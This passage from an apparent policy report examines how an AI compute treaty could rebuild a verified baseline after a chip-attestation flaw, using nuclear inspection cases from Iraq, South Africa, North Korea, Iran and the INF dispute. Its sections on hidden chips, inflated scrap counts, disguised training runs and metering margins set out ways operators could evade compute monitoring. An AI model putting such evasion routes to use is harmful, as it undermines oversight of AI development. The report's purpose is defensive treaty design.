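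Investigators could run a similar test at a data centre by staging a harmless training run of the forbidden size and checking whether the site's managers and power sensors detect it. The result would help them judge a government's claim that a company had cheated without its knowledge. But the flaw alone shows only that cheating was possible, much as control of the waters showed only that the mines could have been seen. In the table, even a rival that certainly knew of the flaw has only a 29 per cent chance of having cheated. That is far short of a standard of no reasonable doubt, so a careful cheat would usually escape a finding of breach.

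The opposite rule would require each inspected state to prove that it had complied. The state has the staff, the buildings and the documents, so it can investigate far more easily than its rival. Nuclear safeguards partly follow this rule. IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153, is the model for agreements with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. Under paragraph 19, the agency's Board of Governors can report a state to the UN Security Council, or take other measures, if it finds that the agency is "not able to verify" that no nuclear material was diverted. The Board doesn't have to find that the state diverted any.

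The paragraph protects the state by requiring the Board to consider how much assurance the safeguards have provided and to give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure the Board. In the example agreement, the first requirement would let a state point to its clean power readings. But a state can't take the Board's finding to arbitration, and the text doesn't distinguish between inspectors whom a state has turned away and inspectors whose own equipment has failed. If the paragraph were copied unchanged into an AI treaty, it could expose both states to penalties on the day the flaw became public.

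The main objection to making states prove their past compliance after a no-fault failure is that they would probably be unable to, because the flaw has destroyed the proof they were relying on. They might also have to reveal commercial or military secrets to fill the gap, and it would be unclear when they had revealed enough.

The remaining option is to presume nothing and report only what the evidence supports. This describes the situation most accurately, but it gives no guidance on what to do next. Governments can then interpret the uncertainty however they like, as happened with Iraq.

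### Iraq, 1991 to 2004

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council required Iraq to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles, and to let inspectors destroy them. That summer, Iraq secretly destroyed many of the weapons itself. It later said it had destroyed most of the documents as well. Until 1995, it denied having had a biological weapons programme. UN inspectors still eliminated large quantities of chemical weapons and a biological weapons factory before they left in December 1998. A new inspectorate, UNMOVIC, began work in November 2002 under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

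Blix (2003), in *The Security Council, 27 January 2003*, reported that Iraq said it had used 19,500 chemical bombs in its war with Iran, but an air force document recorded only 13,000. The 6,500 unaccounted for would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq had also declared 8,500 litres of anthrax and said it had destroyed them all in 1991, but gave no convincing evidence. Iraqi officials thought they should have the benefit of the doubt. Blix told the council that "presumptions do not solve the problem", and would not presume either that the weapons existed or that they didn't.

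Two weeks later, Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*, warned against concluding that unaccounted-for weapons existed, but could not rule it out. Iraq, rather than the inspectors, had to find the evidence. By then Iraq was trying harder to do so. It had supplied the names of 83 people who took part in destroying its chemical weapons, and had suggested measuring how much anthrax it had poured into the ground. Blix's experts doubted that anyone could still measure the quantities after so many years.

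American officials treated the gaps as evidence of weapons. In January 2003, Secretary of State Colin Powell asked where the evidence was that Iraq had destroyed its anthrax and botulinum, according to MERIP, a research group on the Middle East. In February, he told the Security Council that the anthrax discrepancy was "evidence, not conjecture" (Fox News, 2015). According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, all estimates of Iraq's remaining chemical and biological weapons rested on what inspectors could not account for in 1998. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March.

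The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, found no stockpiles. In its 2004 key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, the group judged that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and had probably destroyed its remaining bulk biological agent by 1992. Saddam Hussein had wanted to rebuild the arsenal once sanctions ended, but the group found no credible sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Even with prisoners to question and captured files to read, the group could not document that all the biological agent was gone.

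Iraq had also lied about the anthrax. The Iraq Survey Group's *Bulk BW Agents*, an annex on biological warfare, reports that Iraq had probably made thousands of litres more than it declared. Staff had dumped some of it near a presidential palace and were afraid their own government would find out. They kept to the false account until the war, and the group concluded that this made it impossible for the UN to accept Iraq's version.

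Bayes' rule helps explain the mistake of 2003. Suppose that a government with hidden anthrax would fail to prove its destruction 95 per cent of the time, and that a government that had secretly dumped the anthrax and burned the records might fail 85 per cent of the time. Someone who was 50 per cent sure that the anthrax was hidden should become only 53 per cent sure after seeing the government fail. Failure was likely in either case, so it was weak evidence, even though it seemed damning. Similarly, honest and dishonest states in the example agreement would both be unable to authenticate their old attestations, so that inability would do almost nothing to distinguish them.

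Still, placing the burden of proof on Iraq, together with inspections, helped to extract admissions and get real weapons destroyed. Blix contrasted Iraq with South Africa, which gave up its nuclear weapons voluntarily and won the world's confidence through two years of cooperation with inspectors. A burden of proof is most useful when the state wants to meet it and still has the means to do so.

### Dividing the burden

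The example agreement could set a different burden of proof for each consequence. Extra inspections and checks of past work should need no proof of wrongdoing, since a needless check does little harm. Each state should have to hand over the records the treaty requires it to keep and explain any gaps. An accuser should have to prove a breach before sanctions apply, but should be allowed to rely more freely on indirect evidence, as the International Court of Justice allowed Britain to do.

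Refusing to cooperate is different from being unable to prove compliance. Baker and colleagues note that a treaty could presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate with verification, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural breach. The example agreement should at least make refusal a procedural breach. It should also say that lost or void evidence does not count against any party if the shared flaw caused the loss.

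The technical commission could then report on the past in numbers. Under INFCIRC/153, the technical result of a nuclear inspection is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for, with its margin of error. The commission could report unaccounted-for chip-hours in the same way. A forbidden run takes about 560,000 chip-hours, so an average site with 300,000 unaccounted for, give or take 100,000, could not have completed one alone. The commission would still have to add up the gaps across sites, since an operator could have divided the run among several.

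### Records that survive the flaw

Such accounts require records that don't depend on the chips' keys. Operators should keep power readings, a small sample of network traffic, and a log of each computing job with the model, code and data it used. They should also keep the old software and random seeds, because inspectors need them to repeat a job exactly.

No single party should be able to rewrite these records. Each state and a neutral country could hold copies of the power readings, which reveal relatively little. The sensitive material could stay encrypted at the operator's site, while the operator files a daily cryptographic fingerprint of it in both states' logs. Without those fingerprints, a dishonest operator could invent a history after the flaw was found. An average site would need only 56 hours to generate enough genuine chatbot work to fill a gap of 560,000 chip-hours.

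Even with fingerprints, an operator might hide work by using its chips more efficiently than inspectors assume. If inspectors expect chips to run at 40 per cent of their peak rate and the chips reach 50 per cent, a fifth of the computing is free for other uses. An average site could then complete a forbidden run in under 12 days while appearing to account for everything. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume high efficiency, but warn that honest operators who fall short of it might then be unable to account for all their chips. They propose giving such operators technical help.

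It is harder to decide how long to keep the records, because users' prompts may contain medical data or state secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest storing such data for a short time, perhaps days, especially when checks find no discrepancy. But inspectors would then have nothing to examine after a flaw that lasted 14 months. A compromise is to keep a random sample for much longer, perhaps five years, and delete the rest quickly. Inspectors would choose the sample from the fingerprints, without seeing the data. They should choose only after the operator has filed that day's fingerprints, so that the operator can't adjust its work to suit the selection.

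Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to keeping data for longer. Baker and colleagues' storage estimate assumes that operators keep the data for a month. At the same prices, keeping all of it for five years would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running a model, and keeping a 1 per cent sample would add almost nothing.

### Repeating a sample of past work

With these records, inspectors could extend their random spot checks to past work, using the same guarded cluster. An average site has about 102 million chip-hours to account for over 14 months, and a forbidden run would take up about 0.55 per cent of them. Inspectors would need about 550 samples from the site to have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. Since they don't know which site to suspect, they would need that many from every site, or about 110,000 for each state.

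Repeating the samples would be manageable. If each sample took one chip-hour to repeat, a guarded cluster of 100 chips would finish one state's samples in 46 days. At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost $220,000. Large jobs would be harder to repeat, because a single training step may involve thousands of chips at once, and the cluster would have to repeat it in smaller pieces.

Clean results would restore most of the lost assurance. In the first calculation, the odds that the state was cheating were 1/30 after it lost attestation. A clean result from a check that misses cheating 5 per cent of the time reduces them to 1/600, the same as before the flaw. This works only if the operator could not have falsified the records when it first filed them, for example by using chips at a hidden site to produce the work it claimed to be doing. Rebuilding the baseline therefore includes searching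 for undeclared sites and models.

A mismatch should lead to more samples from the same site before anyone makes an accusation. Random hardware errors would rarely be the cause, since studies that Baker and colleagues cite found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of device operation. Missing software or poor record-keeping is a more likely innocent explanation.

### Amnesty and a cut-off date

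Some states will discover during this work that their own past declarations were wrong. The treaty should give them a limited time to correct the record without penalty, perhaps 90 days from when the commission grades the flaw. Iraq had no such incentive. When it admitted in 1995 that it had hidden missiles, the UN became warier of its statements and made inspections more intrusive. That was a reasonable response to a government that had lied for years, but it also gave Iraq a reason to avoid further admissions.

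The amnesty should protect individuals as well as governments, since the Iraqi scientists were afraid of their own superiors. It should not cover anything the other state has already reported, and a false correction should cancel it.

Amnesty for a forbidden training run is much harder to justify, since other states might break the limit while planning to confess later. The treaty could waive sanctions for the false declaration but require the state to disclose the run, place the model under monitoring and suspend its large training runs for a fixed period. These terms would still have to leave the state better off than if its rival had discovered the run first.

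Finally, the inquiry needs an end. Twelve years after the Gulf War, UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) still covered about 100 open questions in 29 groups. For each group, it suggested what Iraq could do to settle the matter. The Security Council had asked for precise tasks, which UNMOVIC saw as protecting Iraq from new demands once it had met the old ones. An AI treaty should likewise fix the list of questions early. It should also limit them to the period when the attack was possible and close the inquiry after perhaps a year.

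A deadline does help a cheat who can hold out until it passes. UNMOVIC suggested that stronger monitoring might make up for questions that nobody could resolve, and the example agreement could require stronger monitoring at any site with a large gap in its accounts. After the deadline, neither state could cite an old gap as a reason to stop observing the limit. New evidence of an actual breach, such as a defector's copy of a forbidden model, would still reopen the case.

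## Rebuilding a verified baseline

Rerunning old computing jobs can confirm an operator's records, but only for the chips and data centres that a state has declared. In the example agreement, the declaration is also doubtful because inspectors updated it using attestations that are now void. The parties therefore need to re-baseline, which means that each state makes a new baseline declaration and inspectors verify it without relying on the old one.

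### Correct and complete declarations

A declaration is correct if everything on it exists as described, and complete if it leaves nothing out. *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of former inspectors' recollections from PNNL, an American national laboratory, describes how IAEA officials debated in the early 1990s whether a correct declaration was automatically complete. They decided that it wasn't.

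A declaration's correctness is easier to check than its completeness because inspectors can use the declaration to decide where to look. If a state lists 10,000 chips at a site, inspectors can pick serial numbers at random and look for those chips. They have no such list for undeclared chips, so they have to check whether the declared items account for other evidence, such as what the state bought and how much electricity it used. At best, they can report that they searched the likely places and found no undeclared chips.

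Past training runs are harder still. A hidden chip continues to exist and someone may find it, but a hidden run is over.

### South Africa, 1991 to 1993

South Africa built six nuclear bombs in secret and dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. That September it accepted IAEA safeguards, and it then declared its nuclear material without mentioning the bombs. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the declaration was complete.

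Inspectors concentrated on two enrichment plants, which raise the proportion of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need. Enrichment doesn't create uranium-235, so the amount that enters a plant must equal the amount in the enriched product, the depleted uranium left over and the residue in the pipes. If the total is less than what went in, either someone measured badly or some of the product is missing.

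The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) describes how the team calculated this balance. South Africa at first offered only the older plant's operating records. When the team asked for more, it received accounts going back to the mid-1970s, electricity data from 1980 and the plants' estimates of their losses. The inspectors were lucky to get records this old, because safeguards rules required operators to keep them for only five years. According to PNNL, the inspectors recalculated 15 years of operations with hand calculators. They took samples of the paper to the FBI and agencies in other countries, which dated the ink and all confirmed that the records were authentic.

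The IAEA reported an "apparent discrepancy" in the balance at each plant, without giving its size, and accepted both. The older plant's managers had carefully measured their valuable enriched uranium, but had no formal programme for checking measurements of the nearly worthless depleted uranium, which made up much of the balance. Other records, covering electricity use, the hours each part of the plant ran, and material going in and out, agreed with one another and with the declared production. The team concluded that it had no evidence of anything missing from the inventory.

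It had missed a weapons programme, though. The team had even visited an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, where it saw a metal shed with a large concrete ramp inside and heard that the air force used it for storage. The team found no sign of a nuclear test because South Africa had prepared the site for one but never carried it out.

President de Klerk revealed the programme in March 1993. The inspectors came back, checked the dismantled parts against the records for each bomb and filled in the test site. By September they could conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium the older plant could have made matched the declared amount, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, by the former IAEA official Olli Heinonen. Work on the less enriched uranium continued. The IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include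 South Africa among the states whose nuclear material was all in peaceful use.

The inspectors credited much of their success to South Africa's written promise to give them access anywhere, at any time. South Africa had already given up its bombs and wanted to be believed. Two rivals in an AI treaty might also want to be believed, but neither could assume that the other did.

### North Korea, 1992 to 1993

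North Korea made its first declaration in May 1992. It reported that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained about 90 grams from damaged reactor fuel.

Inspectors wiped surfaces in the laboratory where North Korea had separated plutonium and had the dust analysed. Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays into americium in about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. The samples pointed to several separations over about three years. The plutonium also didn't match the waste that North Korea presented as left over from making it.

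More plutonium must therefore have existed than North Korea had declared, but the samples could not show whether the difference was a few grams or enough for a bomb. Measuring all the waste might have settled the question. American satellite photographs showed two undeclared sites that appeared to hold some of it, and in February 1993 the IAEA asked for special inspections of both. The agency can request these inspections, which go beyond routine ones, when the information and explanations a state provides are not enough for the agency to do its job. North Korea answered that the sites were military and refused. In March it gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council.

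The reactor's fuel held the best remaining evidence. By measuring selected rods, inspectors could have learned whether they were the original fuel or had replaced an earlier load whose plutonium was unaccounted for. In 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 rods without letting inspectors set aside the ones they needed. A deal with the United States that October froze the plants and postponed the question of past plutonium production, and the special inspections never took place.

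An AI treaty should bar operators from deleting logs, wiping drives or scrapping chips from the day of the first flaw notice until inspectors have copied or examined what they need. It should also establish in advance the right to special inspections. The MIRI draft requires credible information about dangerous activity before a challenge inspection, and an unexplained gap in a state's accounts should count as such information.

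### Iran, 2021 to 2026

The IAEA has lost track of two different things in Iran, and it expects to recover only one of them.

| | Centrifuges | Enriched uranium |
|---|---|---|
| When monitoring ended | February 2021, and Iran removed the cameras in June 2022 | 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing nuclear sites |
| Last known figures | More than 20,000 installed at declared plants | 9,874.9 kg, including 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent |
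| What inspectors don't know | How many Iran has made and where any spare ones are | How much remains, in what condition and where |
| Prospects | No way to restore the record | Inspectors could measure it again if they could reach it |

Under Iran's 2015 agreement with six powers, the IAEA continuously monitored the manufacture of parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later stopped observing it in stages. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) states that continuity of knowledge about centrifuge production and inventory "will not be possible to restore". Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them today and still not know how many it had made. *Reconstructing Iran's Nuclear Baseline* (Schiff, 2026) cites an estimate by the research project Iran Watch for February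 2021 to May 2025. If Iran made 11 centrifuges for every 10 it installed at declared sites in that period, it would have over 1,300 advanced centrifuges that nobody has accounted for, enough for a small secret plant.

The uranium was much better verified until the bombing. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) notes that inspectors had directly verified 432.9 kg of the 440.9 kg enriched to 60 per cent. That material is a short technical step from weapons grade. The agency's guidelines call for checking it every month, but by November 2026 nobody had checked it for 17 months.

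A declaration can also be too vague to verify. The day before the bombing, Iran told the agency about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had planned to visit it the next day. They still don't know exactly where it is or whether it contains any uranium, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Schiff proposes a separate declaration for each gap. Iran would report all centrifuge production and movement since February 2021, and inspectors would check this against factory visits, purchases of parts and interviews. Iran would also report where its uranium has gone since June 2025, and in what amounts and chemical forms. A deal would name in advance the sites open to inspection, to avoid arguments about whether inspectors had reasonable grounds to enter, and tie some financial relief to each completed step. Schiff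 expects the result to be incomplete even if Iran cooperates fully, because the strikes killed scientists and probably destroyed records. But inspectors could still compare an incomplete declaration with later findings.

A chance to try this seemed to come in June 2026, when the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding that allowed 60 days for talks on a wider deal. Within days they disagreed about what it meant for inspections. Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026) reported that the IAEA's head said it gave inspectors access, while an Iranian deputy foreign minister said there were no such plans. Strikes resumed at the end of June, and President Trump called the memorandum "over" on 8 July, according to Ammon News' *US-Iran 60-day deadline for wider deal expires* (2026). The 60 days ended in August without an agreement, and Al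 Bawaba's *Trump rejects extension of Iran memorandum as 60-day window expires* (2026) reported that Trump did not intend to extend the memorandum.

The IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 on 9 September to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association expects Russia and China to prevent any action there (*IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack, according to the Associated Press (*Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). Western governments replied that no technical obstacle kept inspectors out (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026), but no new declaration has followed.

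Inspectors with access can recount declared chips, as they can Iran's uranium. Past training runs are more like Iran's centrifuge production, where the missing record was the main evidence. The example states should therefore expect a good inventory of chips but a less certain history of training runs. Their treaty should require the two separately so that disputes over the history don't delay the count.

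### What production and computation leave behind

Nuclear inspectors can sometimes use physical evidence when records are poor. The physicist Steve Fetter described this approach in 1993 as nuclear archaeology. In a reactor built from graphite blocks, for example, neutrons slowly change the isotope ratios of boron and other impurities in the graphite. Scientists can measure samples to estimate the reactor's total neutron exposure, and from that the plutonium it could have made, to within a few per cent under good conditions. The method can't show where the plutonium went, but the evidence would be extremely difficult to falsify.

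Computing leaves no comparable trace. A chip used for 56 hours on a forbidden run looks the same as one used for 56 hours to answer questions. Storage drives record how much data is written to them, and training a model involves saving many large files, but an operator can replace a drive or alter its software.

A trained model also differs from plutonium, which is hard to make and hide, and which a state no longer has once it gives it up. A model with 20 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) fits in about 40 gigabytes, so someone could carry it out on a memory stick. If a state admitted a forbidden run and deleted the model in front of inspectors, the inspectors could not rule out another copy. Inspectors in South Africa had the same problem with the weapons documents. They loaded the papers onto trucks and burned them in the desert, but one inspector told PNNL that they had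 no way of knowing whether copies existed.

Inspectors can repeat part of a training run and compare the results, which they cannot do with a dismantled enrichment plant. For most of the history, they will still depend on records, preferably ones that third parties made for purposes other than verification.

### Recounting the chips

Each state would first declare every AI chip it held on a fixed date, by serial number and location. Chips should stay where they are until inspectors have counted and tagged them, so that an operator can't show the same ones at two sites. The technical commission would then compare the count with the number the state should have according to manufacturers' delivery records and customs data. Here is an invented balance for one of the example states.

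| Item | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Deliveries to the state since the first AI chips | 2,180,000 |
| Less recorded exports | 40,000 |
| Less chips that failed and went to scrap | 132,000 |
| Chips the state should have | 2,008,000 |
| Chips that inspectors counted | 2,000,000 |
| Unexplained | 8,000 |

The difference of 8,000 chips is 0.4 per cent of the total. Most warehouses would consider that an excellent result, but 8,000 chips running at half their peak rate could reach the training limit in 70 hours. If the state then finds 5,000 of them still in their boxes at a distributor and proves that a recycler crushed another 2,400, the remaining 600, or 0.03 per cent of the total, could still reach the limit in 39 days.

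The easiest way to hide chips is to report them as scrapped. If 5 per cent fail each year, a state with 2 million discards almost 117,000 in 14 months. An operator that falsely reported 1 per cent of those would have more than 1,100 working chips that are officially scrap. Operators should therefore keep dead chips until an inspector has seen them, which requires little more than storage space.

Delivery records can omit chips, because smuggled chips don't appear in customs data and a state could ask a domestic manufacturer to leave some out. Inspectors can also check records further up the supply chain, as Schiff suggests for centrifuge parts. Advanced AI chips need stacks of high-speed memory that only a few companies make, so the number of stacks sold limits how many chips a manufacturer could have finished. Some stacks are defective, which adds another margin of error, but a state would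 have to falsify several companies' records in the same way to hide a large batch of chips.

### Reconciling electricity with declared work

The next step is to check whether the declared jobs explain the electricity a site used. An average site in the example agreement had about 102 million chip-hours available over the 14 months. Suppose that a chip, with its share of the server, draws 1 kilowatt when busy and 0.3 kilowatts when idle, and that the operator has declared jobs that fill 70 per cent of the time.

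| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Electricity the servers used | 81.2 million kWh |
| Less the idle draw of all the chips (102 million × 0.3) | 30.6 million kWh |
| Extra electricity for computing | 50.6 million kWh |
| Busy chip-hours this implies (50.6 million ÷ 0.7) | 72.3 million |
| Busy chip-hours the operator declared | 71.4 million |
| Unexplained | 0.9 million |

The gap of 0.9 million chip-hours is large enough for one forbidden run of 560,000 chip-hours and part of a second, but it might also be measurement error. A 1 per cent error in the meters could shift the result by 1.2 million chip-hours, and a 2 per cent error in the estimate of the extra power a busy chip draws could shift it by up to 1.4 million. These errors are unrelated and would partly cancel, so the combined margin is about 1.9 million either way. With that margin, the site may have done nothing wrong, or it may have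 hidden a run five times the legal size.

When inspectors add up the sites, errors in individual meters tend to average out. But inspectors would probably use the same power estimate for every chip of one kind, so an error in that estimate would accumulate. If it were 2 per cent too high, they would overlook about 290 million chip-hours across the state's 200 sites, enough for a run about 500 times the limit.

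Hourly readings are much more informative than a 14-month total. If an operator logged all its chips as idle and secretly trained on them for 56 hours, hourly readings would show the site's draw rising from 3 megawatts to 10 when it should have been flat. The operator could instead use 100 chips for nearly eight months, which would add less than 1 per cent to the site's average draw. A meter at the gate might not reveal that, but a meter on each rack of servers would, because racks logged as idle would be drawing three times as much power as they should.

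Power readings also cover a weakness in the spot checks of past jobs. Inspectors do these checks by rerunning jobs the operator reported, so they can't check a claim that the computers were idle. An operator that disguised a forbidden run as chatbot work would risk failing the spot checks, and one that recorded it as idle time would have to explain the electricity it used. The power company's bills are a further check because they don't come from the operator.

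### Reconstructing past training runs

Each state would also list its large training runs, perhaps everything above 10^22 operations, with dates, sites, chips and the resulting models. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in a run at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments in the training data. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on 8 trillion tokens would have taken

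6 × (2 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^12) = 9.6 × 10^23 operations,

just under the limit. If the operator had really used 80 trillion tokens, the run would have been almost ten times as large, and the finished model would be the same size.

To tell these apart, inspectors can use the copies that developers save during training in case a machine fails. They would load the earlier of two successive copies onto the guarded cluster, train it on the declared data and check whether the result matches the later copy. Experts would have to agree beforehand how large a numerical difference to tolerate. Repeating 1 per cent of a run at the limit would occupy a cluster of 100 chips for 56 hours. Inspectors should also check that the model in public use matches the last saved copy, in case training continued after the declared end.

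A model's abilities are a rougher clue. If a company's model performs far better than others supposedly trained with the same amount of computing, inspectors should ask why. The company may have used better methods, or it may have trained the model on a stronger model's answers. That stronger model might be legal and public, or the product of the forbidden training run that inspectors are looking for.

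Interviews help connect this evidence. One inspector who worked on the South African records told PNNL that the operators' individual habits showed in them and would have been very hard to fake. Automated logs show fewer such habits, but engineers remember failed runs, urgent deadlines and the week the cooling broke. Inspectors could ask several people separately about the same month and compare their accounts with the logs. Some staff may have left or worked on only one part of a project. Gaps in memory are also normal, so identical, polished accounts would be more suspicious than slightly inconsistent ones.

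These checks cover only declared chips and sites. A run on undeclared chips in an undeclared building would not appear in the site accounts. The chip balance and each state's intelligence services are the main protection against such a run, and the 600 missing chips show that even a good balance gives little protection.

### How much unexplained difference to accept

If the treaty required every account to balance exactly, neither state could ever establish a baseline. Nuclear safeguards have never met that standard. The IAEA's glossary gives about 1 per cent as the expected measurement error at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, ten times the amount the agency treats as enough for one bomb. The agency compensates with cameras, seals and frequent visits.

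A treaty could set the size of gap that leads to further investigation. The table assumes that gaps at honest sites follow a bell curve centred on zero, and that a margin of error covers two standard deviations. The better measurements reduce the error to 0.2 per cent for the meters and 0.5 per cent for the power estimate.

| Measurements | Investigate gaps above | Honest sites flagged, out of 400 | Chance of flagging a site that hid one run at the limit |
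|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 1.9 million chip-hours | 1.9 million | 9 | 8% |
| Margin of 1.9 million chip-hours | 2.8 million | Fewer than 1 | Under 1% |
| Margin of 0.43 million chip-hours | 0.43 million | 9 | 73% |
| Margin of 0.43 million chip-hours | 0.64 million | Fewer than 1 | 35% |

The stricter thresholds look better as long as exceeding them leads only to more spot checks. A 73 per cent chance of finding a guilty site justifies investigating nine honest ones. These thresholds would be a terrible basis for sanctions, which should still require proof of a breach. Even the rougher measurements would almost always flag a run ten times the limit at a single site, but they would miss it if the operator could spread it evenly over 200 sites, since each would have only 28,000 extra chip-hours. But training across so many sites would be slow and awkward, and spot checks of jobs work just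 as well when the false entries are scattered.

The treaty should limit the margin of error as well as the gap. South Africa's discrepancy was acceptable partly because its bookkeeping had been poor, and a rule that allowed any gap within the margin of error would reward operators for keeping bad meters. A cap of 500,000 chip-hours per site would keep the margin just below the size of one forbidden run. A site that couldn't measure that precisely would have to accept more spot checks and install better meters.

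Some discrepancies also matter regardless of their size. North Korea declared only a few spoonfuls of plutonium, but the evidence contradicted its account of when and how often it had made any. A log entry that lists software released two months after the entry's date would likewise matter more than a few hundred thousand missing chip-hours. The commission should investigate any such contradiction, however small, and should be able to order a special inspection if the operator can't explain it.

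For chips, the states might accept up to 1,000 unexplained chips in each country, or 0.05 per cent, after a thorough search. No number is safe, because 260 chips are enough to reach the training limit in 90 days. But Scher and colleagues doubt that intelligence services could find a hidden site of around 1,000 chips anyway, so a stricter figure would mostly penalise honest record-keeping errors. The safety margin in the training limit makes the remaining risk easier to accept.

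When the work is finished, the commission should publish the new baseline with its uncertainty: the number of chips counted, the number unexplained and the largest training run that the evidence can't exclude. Defence planners could also use the last figure, since each government would know how large a model its rival might have. Continuity of knowledge would begin again on the date of publication.

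## Preventing false claims of failure as a way out of the treaty

Rebuilding a baseline takes months, and both states have to stay in the treaty until inspectors finish. A government that already wants to leave might report a flaw that doesn't exist. A claim is pretextual if the government knows it is false or exaggerated and makes it to escape an obligation. A mistaken claim made in good faith can look the same from outside.

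If the attestation flaw is real, a government that has wanted to leave the treaty for years can also use it as an excuse. Laboratory tests would expose an invented flaw, but they would only strengthen this excuse by confirming that the flaw exists.

Intent is hard to prove in all these cases. The evidence would be in secret papers and private conversations, and officials in the same government may want different things. Engineers might report a flaw in good faith to a minister who wants a reason to leave the treaty. An AI treaty therefore needs rules that give the same result whatever the motive for reporting a flaw.

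### The dispute that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned US and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Its inspections ended in 2001. In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, but published no evidence. It did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019).

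*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, from November 2018, explains the American charge against Russia. The treaty allowed tests beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had used this exception to fly the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres, and had then tested the same missile at shorter distances from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range.

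Russia denied any violation and did not acknowledge the existence of the 9M729 missile until the United States named it. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 without progress. In January 2019, Russia offered to show the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In return, it asked the United States to demonstrate that its missile defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The United States refused and demanded that Russia verifiably destroy the missile and its launchers.

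On 23 January Russia displayed the canister and launcher of its 9M729 missile to journalists and foreign military attachés. It said the missile was half a metre longer than an older, legal one because it had a bigger warhead and different guidance, and that it could fly only 480 kilometres. American and NATO officials stayed away, calling the event a publicity exercise.

Looking at the canister could not have settled the question, because a missile's range depends on what is inside. The War Zone's *Russia Shows Off Parts Of Its Controversial Cruise Missile System* points out that the canister was only six inches shorter than the RK-55, a missile that the Soviet Union cancelled because the treaty would have banned it. A long Russian test flight would have proved the American charge, but a short one could not have disproved it, because a missile that comes down after 480 kilometres may have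 flown without a full load of fuel.

The two governments also contradicted each other about past tests, and outsiders had to decide which to believe. At the display, a Russian general said that, apart from intercontinental missiles, all ground-to-ground missiles tested at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the limit. Podvig (2019), in *Moscow shows the 9M729 missile*, urged Washington to say publicly whether this was false. The United States had privately given Russia the coordinates of the tests and the names of the companies involved. But Coats thought Russia was asking for more details to learn how American intelligence had detected the violation, so publishing them risked revealing its methods.

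Evidence from the war in Ukraine supports the American account of the range. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) cites a military source as saying that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometres. Reuters also reviewed images of debris with the missile's markings from an attack that same day on a village over 600 kilometres from Russian territory. Russia could have modified the missile after the treaty ended, so a flight in 2025 does not prove its range in 2019, but the Russian figure of 480 kilometres looks much less believable.

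Russia complained in turn that American target missiles, which flew about 1,000 kilometres in missile defence tests, were banned weapons, and it made a similar charge about armed drones. The United States replied that the treaty allowed old rocket stages to be used for research and that drones are reusable aircraft rather than missiles.

The complaint about the launchers in Romania was harder to answer. They were a land version of the Mk 41, which American ships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. American officials said the land version lacked the software and equipment to fire them. But the Congressional Research Service thought it might be difficult to convince Russia of this because the treaty, unlike earlier arms agreements for similar systems, did not require visible differences between the two versions.

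Sixteen days after the INF Treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based Mk 41 launcher in California, and the missile flew more than 500 kilometres (Dahlgren, 2019, *US Conducts Post-INF Ground-Launched Missile Test*). The test proved that a Mk 41 on land could launch a Tomahawk, but not that the launchers in Romania could do so without changes.

The American and Russian governments both had other reasons to want to end the INF Treaty. When President Trump announced the American withdrawal in October 2018, he cited Russian violations but also China, which had never joined and was building missiles of the kind the treaty banned. Russia's defence minister had told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave so that it could counter Iran, Pakistan and China. The American charge that Russia had violated the treaty was probably true, but it was also convenient,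 and nobody could say whether the United States would have stayed if Russia had complied.

The United States gave notice of withdrawal from the INF Treaty on 2 February 2019 and immediately suspended its obligations, citing a material breach by Russia. Russia suspended its own obligations the same day. The treaty formally ended on 2 August, after the required six months' notice, but neither side considered itself bound during that time.

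### The Open Skies withdrawals

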